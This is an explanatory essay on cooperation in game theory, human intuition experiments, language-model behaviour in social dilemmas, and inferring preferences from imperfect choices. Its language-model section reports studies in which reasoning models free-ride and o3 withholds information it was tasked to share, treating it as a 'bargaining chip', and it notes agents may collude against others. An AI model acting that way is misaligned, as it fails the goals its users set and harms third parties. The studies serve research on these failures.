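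In a study published in 2005, Becker, Carter and Naeve had members of the Game Theory Society play this game. Of the 45 who submitted a single number, only three chose 2, and 33 chose 95 or more. Their high claims may have been rational. If Ana thinks that Ben is equally likely to claim 96, 97, 98, 99 or 100, she can expect €97.60 from claiming 96 or 97, but only €4 from claiming 2. Under expected utility theory, she should then make a high claim. The collapse to €2 also requires each traveller to be sure that the other is rational, that the other is sure of this too, and so on.

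### When it pays not to calculate

In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen imagined a conversation between two people who care only about themselves. One asks the way to the railway station. The other points to the post office instead and asks him to post a letter on the way. The first agrees, intending to open the letter and see whether it contains anything valuable.

People like this miss many opportunities because nobody can rely on them. Suppose Ana can clear Ben's path first, and Ben then decides whether to clear hers. Once she has cleared his, Ben gets 3 by staying in and 2 by returning the favour, so a calculating Ben stays in. Ana foresees this and does nothing. But if she knows that Ben always returns favours without thinking, she clears his path and both get 2. Ben gets one point less by returning the favour than he would by staying in, but without the habit he would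 have got nothing.

Thomas Schelling analysed such problems in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one of his examples, a kidnapper wants to release his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim promises to stay silent, but both know that he'll have no reason to keep the promise once he is free. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to something shameful, so that the kidnapper can blackmail him. This makes going to the police a worse option for the victim, but it benefits him because the kidnapper now has less reason to fear releasing him.

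The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions can bind people in the same way. Someone who would feel guilty about cheating will keep a promise even when breaking it would benefit them. This helps them find partners only if others can recognise the trait. Suppose Ana clears paths only for people who seem to return favours, and judges each person correctly with probability d. Someone who returns favours then earns 2d on average, and someone who calculates their own advantage earns 3(1 − d). Returning favours earns more if Ana is right more than 60% of the time.

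Simple rules can also settle questions that rational analysis leaves open. Suppose that two people each write down a share of €100, and get what they wrote only if the shares add up to no more than 100. Every split that adds up to exactly 100, such as 70 and 30, is a Nash equilibrium, so rationality alone does not determine which they should choose. Two people who both follow the rule of equal division will ask for 50 each and get it.

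Tit-for-tat is a rule for people who meet repeatedly: cooperate the first time, then do whatever the other player did last time. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, although it was among the simplest entries. Over ten snowfalls, the points are:

| Player | Against tit-for-tat | Against someone who always stays in |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 20 | −1 |
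| Always stays in | 3 | 0 |

Tit-for-tat never earns more than its partner, but its users do well when they meet one another. In a group of ten where everyone plays everyone else, if two people use tit-for-tat and the other eight always stay in, the two earn 12 points each and the others earn 6 each.

### Is rationality to blame?

Defenders of ideal rationality can reply that the problem comes from the players' goals or circumstances. If Ana values each of Ben's points at w of her own, clearing his path is worth 3w − 1 points to her. She will do it whenever w is above one third, which is consistent with expected utility theory.

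Unselfish agents can still face the same dilemma if they want different things. The neighbours could instead be two charities, each devoted to a different town, and the points could be lives saved there. Each charity can give up saving one life in its own town to save three in the other. Neither will do so, although both towns would gain if both did.

Institutions are another solution. If Ana and Ben can sign a contract that fines anyone who stays in 2 points, clearing becomes the better choice for both, and two rational neighbours would sign. However, somebody has to enforce the contract.

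Repetition can work without an enforcer. Suppose that after each snowfall there is a probability δ of another, and that Ben uses tit-for-tat. If Ana always clears, she can expect 2 ÷ (1 − δ) points in total. If she always stays in, she gets 3 once and nothing afterwards. Clearing is at least as good if

2 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 3, or δ ≥ 1/3.

So two selfish, calculating neighbours can cooperate for as long as it keeps snowing. But they can also both stay in every time, because if each expects the other always to stay in, staying in is the best reply. Cooperation can also break down if they know which snowfall will be the last. Against tit-for-tat over ten snowfalls, Ana earns 21 points by clearing nine times and then staying in, compared with 20 for clearing every time. If Ben expects this, he has no reason to clear at the tenth snowfall, so neither has a reason to clear at the ninth, and so on back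 to the first.

*A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty* describes an experiment in which participants played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with each of ten successive partners. They learned not to cooperate as they gained experience. We would expect this if they gradually worked out the argument about the last round, but they may have been reacting to partners who had failed to cooperate.

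The reply works less well for commitment. Ben would choose to become someone who returns favours if he could, and defenders can say that this choice is itself rational. But once Ana has cleared his path, he has to stop asking which action benefits him most. A designer who accepts this reasoning would build an agent that keeps its commitments rather than one that recalculates at every step.

### Cooperating by working out what others value

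Tit-for-tat works badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players stays in by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates back, and they take turns staying in until another accident happens. While this lasts, each averages one point per snowfall instead of two.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested whether an agent that reasons about its partner can do better. Their agent has a theory of mind, meaning that it infers what others want and believe from what they do. It chooses the action that maximises

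U = own payoff + b × partner's payoff,

where b is its degree of belief that the partner has this same utility function. It starts with b at 0.5, so clearing a path is worth −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, and it cooperates. It then updates b by Bayes's rule.

Suppose the agent divides its remaining belief equally between a selfish partner and one who always helps, and that everyone does the opposite of what they intend 5% of the time. If the partner stays in on the first day, b falls to 9% and the agent stops helping. If the partner stays in after clearing the path three times, b stays at about 67%, because a selfish partner is very unlikely to have cleared it three times by accident. The agent therefore keeps helping, whereas tit-for-tat would retaliate.

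Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues ran simulations in which players tended to copy whoever earned most. Their Bayesian agent beat tit-for-tat and other well-known rules under most of the conditions they tried. Cooperation based on those rules broke down once players made errors more than 10% of the time, but the Bayesian agent still came out ahead at two to three times that rate. It also worked in games whose payoffs changed every time, for which tit-for-tat is not defined.

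This is good evidence that careful inference can sustain cooperation, and that simple rules are not always the best way to achieve it. It does not support selfish calculation, because the agent's utility function gives weight to other players' payoffs. Selfish players still won when partners met only once or twice, or when they met once and outsiders rarely saw what they did.

Understanding other people can also reduce cooperation. In *Minds and cooperation*, Wu (2025) models a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and some people return favours while others never do. Cooperation survives if first movers assume that the other person would act as they would, but collapses if they recognise that people differ. With the snow payoffs, Ana should clear Ben's path only if she thinks there is at least a one in three chance that he'll return the favour. If she assumes that he is like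 her, she will clear it even when most people would not return the favour.

Experiments on people also give mixed results on how the ability to read others relates to cooperation. *Theory-of-mind Ability and Cooperation* (Ridinger and McBride, 2017) found that people who were better at reading others cooperated more when players moved in turn than when they moved simultaneously. *Theory of Mind predicts cooperative behavior* (DeAngelo and McCannon, 2017) found that people who were better at reading others cooperated less and earned more.

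### Do people cooperate by intuition?

If not calculating helps people cooperate, we might expect them to cooperate more when they have no time to think. The psychologist David Rand and his colleagues proposed the social heuristics hypothesis to explain why this would happen. In daily life people usually meet again, so cooperating benefits them and becomes a habit. They carry this habit into one-off experiments with strangers, where if they thought for a moment they would realize that cooperating doesn't benefit them.

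In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012), Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported ten studies and found that people who decided faster cooperated more. In their basic game, four people each receive 40 cents and choose how much to put into a common pot, which the researchers double and divide equally. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 80 cents, but someone who keeps their 40 cents while the other three contribute everything ends up with a dollar. To test whether speed was the cause, the researchers told some participants to decide within ten seconds and made others wait at least that long.

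Rand's 2016 meta-analysis, *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, pooled 67 studies with 17,647 participants. Encouraging intuition led to 17.3% more cooperation in games where cooperating could not benefit the player, a difference of about six percentage points. It made no significant difference in games where cooperating could benefit the player, as the hypothesis predicts.

Then 21 laboratories repeated one of the 2012 experiments. In the main analysis of the *Registered Replication Report* (2017), participants under time pressure contributed 0.37 percentage points less than those who had to wait. In the original data, they had contributed 8.6 points more. But 65.9% of the participants under time pressure missed the deadline, so this was a weak test of quick decisions. Among those who kept to the time limits, people under pressure contributed 10.37 points more.

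That second comparison is misleading, because people who answer quickly may differ from people who don't. Suppose half of all people are quick and contribute 70% of their money, half are slow and contribute 50%, and time pressure changes nobody's choice. If the researchers drop everyone who misses the deadline, only the quick people remain in the time-pressure group, and they average 70%. Nearly everyone in the other group can wait, so that group averages 60%. The researchers would find a ten-point difference between the groups even though time pressure had no effect.

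Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues (2020), in *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited*, kept such participants in their analysis of 82 experiments with 29,315 people. Intuition increased cooperation by 2.19 percentage points overall, but this result depended on six experiments in which participants were told to rely on emotion rather than reason. Without those six, the effect was about one percentage point and not statistically distinguishable from zero. A single study would need more than 50,000 participants to detect an effect that small reliably.

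Telling people to follow their hearts is a poor test of whether intuition is cooperative. Capraro (2019), in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, warns that people given such explicit instructions may do what they think an intuitive person is supposed to do. Relying on emotion also does not necessarily mean deliberating less, since thinking at length about a stranger's needs can increase a person's sympathy.

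Rand (2019), in *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation*, replied with an analysis of 91 experiments. He argued that Kvarven and colleagues had found no effect because they left out games in which players move in turn. When Kvarven and colleagues added those games, they still found no significant effect.

Better experiments have produced mixed evidence for Rand's view. Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018), in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, got most participants to meet the deadline and found more cooperation under time pressure. But Isler, Gächter and colleagues (2021), in *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions*, found no effect of a ten-second limit that 94% of participants met. With a five-second limit, people contributed slightly less than those who had to wait, 6.2 tokens out of ten compared with 6.5.

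The difference came from a version of the game in which the tokens started in the common pot and people had to refrain from taking them. When people had to give, time pressure did not change the average contribution, though fewer people gave nothing under time pressure (0.8%) than after a delay (4.8%). All of these effects were small. Expectations about what others would do, together with willingness to cooperate if others did, explained much more of people's behaviour.

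Intuition might still matter for some people and not others. In D'Ecclesiis, Pancotto and colleagues (2026), *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?*, 652 participants chose among three ways of dividing 96 points between themselves and three strangers. The most equal division gave the chooser six points (€0.18) less than the most selfish one. Among people who said they often take others' perspectives, those who took longer chose somewhat less generously, but there was no clear pattern among the rest. The researchers did not control how long people took, so slower choices may reflect a harder decision rather than more deliberation. Kvarven, Strømland and Torsvik (2025), in *Estimating Heterogeneity in Intuitive Prosociality*, imposed time pressure on a representative sample of 1,390 Norwegians deciding how much money to share, and concluded that earlier findings linking intuition to generosity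 were probably false positives.

These experiments give little support to the idea that thinking makes people selfish, or to the opposite idea that more deliberation reliably makes them more cooperative. We can't conclude from either result whether commitments are valuable, because someone can keep a promise after thinking about it for an hour.

### When social heuristics do harm

Quick social judgements can be unkind. In a later version of his review, from 2023, Capraro concludes that intuition favours self-preservation. He argues that people intuitively avoid being harmed, avoid harming others, especially when this would put themselves at risk, and dislike having less than others. The earlier version cites an experiment in which people relied more on stereotypes while doing another mental task.

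A heuristic can also reflect unfair expectations. Rand, Brescoll and colleagues found that encouraging intuition made women give away more money but did not have this effect on men. They argue that others expect women to be generous and punish them if they are not, so women learn generosity as a habit. The habit protects them from punishment but leaves them with less money.

The best-known harmful heuristic is favouring one's own group. In 1971 Henri Tajfel and colleagues told schoolboys that they belonged to one of two groups, based on something as trivial as how they had guessed the number of dots on a screen. The boys gave more money to members of their own group, and often accepted less for their group if this increased its lead over the other one. Cooperation within a group can itself harm outsiders. For example, when two shops successfully cooperate by using tit-for-tat to keep their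 prices high, their customers pay more.

More reasoning does not necessarily fix this. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe their Bayesian agent as "a parochial cooperator" because it values the welfare only of players it believes to be of its own type. Better inference helps it identify those players but does not make it value the welfare of anyone else.

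## Cooperation by language models that reason more

Experiments on people can hurry or delay a decision, but they cannot control how much someone thinks. Researchers have more control over language models. They can make a model write out more steps before it answers, or compare it with a version trained to reason at length. Li and Shirado (2025) used both methods in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* to test whether models show the pattern that Rand and colleagues reported in people, who seemed generous when they decided quickly and selfish when they had time to think.

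### Less cooperation after reasoning

Li and Shirado ran a public goods game and a prisoner's dilemma 100 times each on eight models. The public goods game was their main one, and Rand and colleagues had earlier given it to people. Four players contribute to a common pot, which doubles the contributions and splits them equally. In Li and Shirado's version, each player has 100 points and contributes all of them or none. The prompt does not tell the model to maximise its own points. The table pairs each standard model with a counterpart that reasons at length and shows how often each cooperated.

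| Standard model → reasoning counterpart | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → the same with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

The large drops in cooperation are in OpenAI's and Google's models. DeepSeek-V3 seldom cooperated to begin with, and Claude's cooperation barely changed. But Claude became less generous in another game, where it could give any share of its 100 points to a partner who had none. It gave 41 points on average without extended thinking and 32 with it.

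GPT-4o and o1 differ in their training as well as in how much they reason, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. Li and Shirado therefore also had GPT-4o write out a chain of intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") before it chose. With 15 steps, cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%, and most of the drop came within the first five or six steps. In one run, the last step GPT-4o set itself was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", although the prompt had not mentioned self-interest. Asking GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut cooperation by 58%, but a model may take such a request as a sign that its first answer was wrong.

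In a further experiment, GPT-4o and o1 played ten rounds in groups of four. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 earned 740. These figures appear to be gains over what players would have earned by keeping everything, with a maximum possible gain of 4,000. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall. In groups with two of each model, cooperation settled below 50%.

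In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models a way to enforce cooperation. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model received 20 tokens each and chose between two institutions. Both had a common project that multiplied contributions by 1.6 and split the result among the members. In the sanctioning institution, members could also reward one another, or pay one token to take three from someone else. The researchers did not give the models a goal in the prompts. They adapted the game from a 2006 experiment on people, in which nearly everyone ended up choosing the sanctioning institution.

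| Player | Average contribution (out of 20) |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 |
| People | 18.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 12.6 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 |

Every standard model contributed more than every reasoning model. But o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings, whereas GPT-4o had cooperated less when it wrote out more steps. The extra contributions did not make o3-mini better off. At the highest setting it earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished, because its punishments destroyed more tokens than its contributions created. All the models rewarded more often than they punished, whereas people did the reverse.

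### Newer models

In 2025, a model's failure to cooperate seemed to be associated with reasoning, but *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that this was no longer so. In one-shot dilemmas, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash almost always defected (chose the uncooperative option). Gemini 3 Flash did so whether reasoning was switched on or off. GPT-4o, the oldest model in the study, cooperated about half the time in most games, but only about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

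However, Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the correct way to do that, so a model that defects is following its instructions. We cannot infer from this result what these models would do with the more open prompt that Li and Shirado used.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared 25 models in 38 games, most of which lasted ten rounds. The models played about equally well in games of coordination and competition, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates are not fully comparable, because Claude Opus 4.6 and eight other frontier models played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, while the other 16 models also played one another. Among those 16, the rates still ranged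 from 1.5% to 56.8%.

A model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability. Cooperation rates barely differed between versions of the same model with and without extended thinking. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time with it and 28.5% without, and both versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated between 39% and 40% of the time. Successive models from one company could differ far more. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in its GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's Flash models.

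Models that cooperate at similar rates can also do so in different ways. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine, then defected every time in round ten, the last round, when nobody could retaliate. This is what a player who wants only points should do against tit-for-tat. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10% to 20% for people in similar games.

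### Contracts and mediators

If models defect because defecting scores higher, a designer can change the incentives. Tewolde and colleagues tested four ways to do this: repeating the game with the same partner, showing players their partners' past behaviour, letting them hand their decision to a mediator, and letting them sign a contract.

The contracts work like the fine that could get Ana and Ben to clear each other's paths, except that the other player receives the points. If anyone who stays in must give 2 points to a neighbour who has cleared a path, each player does better by clearing, whatever the other does.

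A mediator acts for the players under a rule it announces in advance. Suppose it will clear both paths if Ana and Ben both hand over their decisions, but will stay in for anyone who hands over alone. If Ben hands over his decision, Ana gets 2 by doing the same and 0 by staying in. If Ben keeps his decision and stays in, she gets 0 either way. Handing over her decision therefore never leaves her worse off than staying in.

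The models had to write the contracts and the mediators' rules themselves, then vote on which proposal to use. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most.

| Change to the game | Average payoff | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
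| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | not measured |
| Reputation, partners' own record only | 0.32 | not measured |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In the original game, competition between models drives out the few that cooperate, but adding repetition, mediation or contracts makes it drive out those that don't. The models usually justified cooperating by citing their own payoffs. This supports the defenders of ideal rationality who blame failures to cooperate on people's circumstances, since the same self-interested goal led to defection in one game and cooperation in another.

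But rational analysis would not have predicted the differences between the remedies. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of the four can sustain full cooperation among rational players, if repeated games are likely enough to continue and reputations include the longer records. Everyone defecting also remains an equilibrium, and the proof does not determine which equilibrium players will reach. Giving models the longer records even lowered their payoffs. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a mediator even when doing so would have benefited them.

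### When a longer memory makes things worse

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, found stronger evidence that more information can harm cooperation. They had copies of seven openly available models play four dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of another round each time. They varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none to 80. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the visible history grew. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it could see two rounds and 21% when it could see 80. Most models also cooperated little when they could see no past rounds, so cooperation was usually highest with a short visible history.

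This looks like a less-is-more effect, because the models did worse with extra information that they gave up nothing to get. The cause seems to differ from the one in forecasting, where flexible methods fit the noise in small samples. Liu and colleagues suggest that one stray defection provokes retaliation, and that the record of the defection then stays visible for dozens of rounds and provokes more retaliation. To test whether the content of the history mattered or only its length, they kept 80 rounds visible in a trust game but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models. Length alone therefore did not cause the problem. But the test does not show that the models had misread their real histories, because a player who believes that its partner has nearly always cooperated has a good reason to cooperate.

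An ideally rational player could ignore all but the last two rounds, so a longer record could not lower its expected score against a given partner. This is not guaranteed when the partner's memory grows too, because the partner may then behave differently. Liu and colleagues also paired players who could see two rounds with players who could see 80. The players with the longer memory cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout.

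Explicit reasoning often made the decline in cooperation worse. With 80 rounds visible in the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time when it answered at once and 7% of the time when it reasoned first. But for these comparisons Liu and colleagues picked the game in which each model did worst, and their full results include cases where reasoning increased cooperation. In the public goods game with 80 rounds visible, Gemma-3-12B contributed essentially nothing when it answered at once and cooperated 53% of the time when it reasoned.

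Whether a model cooperates may depend more on what it reasons about than on whether it reasons. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences, all from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation in that game rose from 50% to almost 100%. Cooperation also rose in two games that were not in the training data, from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveller's dilemma. The researchers had selected the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. A harder test would pair it with a partner that exploits it, since a model that always cooperates does well against copies of itself.

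### Why did the reasoning models cooperate less?

The most informative comparisons change how much a single model reasons and leave its other training alone.

| Model and game | Cooperation with less reasoning | Cooperation with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one-shot public goods | 96% | 33% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one-shot public goods | 99% | 93% |
| o3-mini, public goods with sanctions (share of tokens contributed) | 46% | 63% |
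| Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeated games | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game with a long history | 100% | 7% |
| Gemma-3-12B, public goods with a long history | about 0% | 53% |

Reasoning can greatly reduce cooperation, but it does not do so reliably. One explanation for the drops is that reasoning makes models more rational. A model whose only goal is to score points should defect in a one-shot dilemma, and reasoning helps it work this out. This explanation fits Tewolde and colleagues' finding that models that defect in one-shot games cooperate once contracts make it worthwhile.

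It does not fit an experiment in which models lost nothing by sharing information. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model tasks that required information held by the other copies, and told them to maximise the group's total revenue. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many tasks as a simple program that asked for everything it needed and answered every request. The weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Across eight models, performance did not correlate with general capability (r = 0.16), although with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

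Yadav and colleagues then automated one half of the exchange at a time. When the system answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the program's output, so it could do the work. When the system made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, o3 reached 15%. In its private notes, o3 often mentioned withholding or bargaining, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". A small bonus for each piece sent nearly tripled its output. A rational agent with the assigned goal would not have held anything back, so o3 seems to have bargained out of habit, though there was nothing to bargain over. The method is less convincing for o3-mini, which did worse with automated requests (17%) than without them, possibly because the number of requests itself caused problems.

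Another possibility is that models read "maximise your points" too narrowly. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. With a neutral prompt, the models nearly always cooperated in the first round and always cooperated after both players had cooperated. Adding "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro defect almost always, while GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B still based their choices on the previous round.

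The neutral prompt had already described the total number of points as the player's reward, so the extra sentence did not change the game. Constant defection also scores poorly when the game repeats. With Pal and colleagues' payoffs, it earns 14 points over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, while constant cooperation earns 30. Three of the models therefore seem to have reacted to the sentence's competitive tone without working out what it required. Li and Shirado's prompt had no such sentence, so a narrow reading can explain their results only if the models supplied the goal themselves, as GPT-4o did when it listed self-interest among its steps.

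Models have also read a great deal of game theory, so they may recognise a textbook game and repeat the textbook answer, and longer reasoning would give them more opportunity to do so. This may contribute to some results, particularly in the prisoner's dilemma, but it does not explain the overall pattern. When Pal and colleagues announced that a game would last exactly ten rounds, four models cooperated in every round and GPT-5 defected only in the last, although the textbook answer is to defect throughout. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retold their game as a story, Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini behaved largely the same. The task in which o3 withheld information is not a textbook game.

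Differences in training best explain the evidence. They would account for the variation between companies, the shifts between generations and the small effect of extended thinking on Claude. However, the explanation is incomplete because no one has identified which part of the training is responsible. Li and Shirado speculate that reasoning methods carry over a competitive outlook from games like poker, in which one player's gain is another's loss. A developer could investigate by testing versions of one model saved at different stages of training, as Højmark and colleagues did for reward-seeking.

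Tewolde and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in one model but always told it to maximise its points, while Pal and colleagues varied the instruction but not the amount of reasoning. An experiment that varied both in the same model would show whether reasoning makes a model selfish or makes it better at pursuing a selfish goal given in the prompt. Only the first result would count against building machines that reason more, though the second would make the choice of goal more important.

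### From games to deployed agents

Running one prompt 100 times shows how consistently a model answers that prompt, but not how it will behave in other situations. Since a single added sentence can make a cooperative model defect, a deployed agent's instructions may matter more than its default behaviour. A purchasing agent told to get the lowest possible price has a goal much like maximising its own points, so it may stop cooperating with a long-standing supplier.

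Cooperation rates also go out of date quickly. A company that replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano would have swapped a model that cooperated half the time for one that almost never did. The newest models in these studies, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, already have successors. Affonso acknowledges that nobody has tested whether these tendencies carry over to ordinary conversation with real money at stake.

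A high rate of cooperation is not always desirable. An agent that keeps cooperating in the last round of a negotiation may be giving away its user's money. Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents that cooperate with one another can also collude against everyone else.

The games are more useful for finding failures and testing remedies than for predicting how often a deployed agent will cooperate. Developers whose agents share too little information can use Yadav and colleagues' method to find out whether the cause is a lack of cooperation or a lack of ability. For o3, which failed to cooperate, a bonus for sharing raised output by 191%, compared with 83% for explicit instructions to answer every request. GPT-4.1-mini performed poorly even when the system answered all its requests, and the instructions raised its output by 64%, compared with 20% for the bonus.

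## Learning what people want from imperfect choices

A purchasing agent that cooperates well with suppliers still has to know what its user wants. Few people can list everything they care about in a phone or a holiday, so developers also have systems learn from what people choose. Researchers call this reward inference, and they usually assume people choose rationally apart from random errors. Systematic errors don't average out over many choices as random ones do, so more data can make a system more confident in a wrong answer.

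### The Boltzmann-rational model

The standard model gives the probability that a person chooses option A:

P(A) = exp(β·u(A)) ÷ Σ exp(β·u(x)), summed over all the options x.

Here u is the person's utility and β is the rationality parameter. If β is zero, the person chooses at random. As β grows, the person comes closer to always choosing the best option. Researchers call someone who chooses this way Boltzmann-rational, after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who used a formula of the same form to describe the energies of particles.

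With two options, the formula rearranges to

u(A) − u(B) = (1/β) × ln[P(A) ÷ P(B)].

Suppose a traveller picks the train over the plane 73% of the time. The logarithm of 0.73 ÷ 0.27 is about 1, so the utility gap is 1 if β is 1, and 0.5 if β is 2. The choices determine only the gap multiplied by β.

This often does not matter, because the train ranks higher either way. But it matters when a system compares people. If Ana picks a tent over a pump 73% of the time and Ben does so 95% of the time, β times the gap is about three times as large for Ben as for Ana. Ben may want the tent more, or he may make fewer mistakes. An assistant meant to give the tent to whoever values it more has to assume which explanation is right.

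The system can also get wrong which option a person values more. Suppose someone with a β of 1 picks donuts over a vegetarian meal 73% of the time, but the smell of donuts adds two points to their appeal at the moment of choice, a pull the person does not endorse on reflection. The donuts' appeal exceeds the meal's by 1, so their value exceeds the meal's by 1 − 2 = −1, which means the person values the vegetarian meal more.

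### Allowing for temptation

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that allows for such cases. Its model of a person can include false beliefs or hyperbolic discounting, in which an outcome d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k measures impatience. If k is 1 and each step is a day, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which counts for only $55. But $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days, by $3.44 to $3.23, so the person prefers the $110 now but will prefer the $100 when day 30 arrives.

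In their examples, a diner walks around a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. Suppose k is 1, a donut is worth 10 and a meal at the vegetarian café is worth 28. One donut shop is two steps away. The café is five steps away in another direction, on a route that passes a second donut shop after three steps. At the start, the café counts for 28 ÷ 6 = 4.7 and the nearest donut for 10 ÷ 3 = 3.3, so the diner sets out for the café. At the door of the second shop, a donut counts for its full 10 and the café for 28 ÷ 3 = 9.3. A diner who did not foresee this eats a donut, while one who did would have taken a seven-step route to the café that avoids the shop, because 28 ÷ 8 = 3.5 is still more than 3.3.

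A learner that models impatience can infer from the first diner's walk that the café is worth more than 20, or the diner would have gone to the nearest donut shop, and less than 30, or the diner would have walked past the second one. If the learner allows only for random errors, it interprets the walk as an inefficient route to a donut.

Evans and colleagues also tested their model on a diner who ate donuts twice and took the long way round to the café once. The model gave a 0.59 probability that the diner preferred the café, while a version without impatience inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% said the diner preferred the café, but the margin of error was seven points, so people may have been evenly split. A separate experiment gives stronger evidence that people allow for temptation. When 120 people knew the diner had gone to the café before,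 they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation of the new walks.

This learner could recognise impatience only because its designers had included it among the possible explanations. People came up with other explanations. When they did not know whether the diner was familiar with the area, many suggested that he had gone to a noodle shop without realising it was closed, or that he liked one donut shop better than the other.

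### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal values

Instead of listing people's biases in advance, a system might learn them from behaviour along with people's values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that it cannot do so without further assumptions. They divide a person into two parts. The reward function R states how good each action is in each situation. The planner p is the procedure that turns the reward function into behaviour, mistakes included. If π stands for what the person would do in every situation, a planner and a reward function fit the person when

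p(R) = π.

The theorem is that for any behaviour π and any reward function, some planner produces π when given that reward function. The proof is very short, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π.

Consider a man who smokes every day and tells his friends that he wants to stop. Four planner-reward pairs fit him equally well:

| What he values | How he turns values into behaviour |
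|---|---|
| Whatever he does (1 point for his actual action, 0 for any other) | Fully rational: takes the best action |
| Anything but what he does (−1 for his actual action, 0 for any other) | Fully anti-rational: takes the worst action |
| Nothing (0 for every action) | Indifferent: follows a routine that ignores value |
| Health more than cigarettes | Plans sensibly but gives in to cravings |

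The first three are called degenerate pairs, because they would fit anything he did and reveal nothing about what would help him. What he says can't show which explanation is right, since talking is behaviour too. In the first explanation, he values both smoking and telling people that he wants to stop.

This ambiguity is more serious than the others in reward inference. The choice of unit for utility is harmless, and watching a rational person in enough different environments can resolve most of the rest. But this ambiguity remains even if the learner knows what the person would do in every possible situation. It can also lead to very large losses. Drawing on earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that whatever the learner does, some reward function that fits the person's behavior would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

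### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists face a similar problem because infinitely many theories fit any set of observations. They usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. We might hope that the simplest explanation of the smoker is the sensible one in the last row.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that describes both the planner and the reward function. The shortest program for the sensible explanation already predicts what the smoker would do in any situation. A programmer can turn it into the fully rational explanation by adding a few lines that give one point to the predicted action and then choose the action with the most points. The shortest program for the fully rational explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the one for the sensible explanation. The same method works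 for the other two degenerate pairs.

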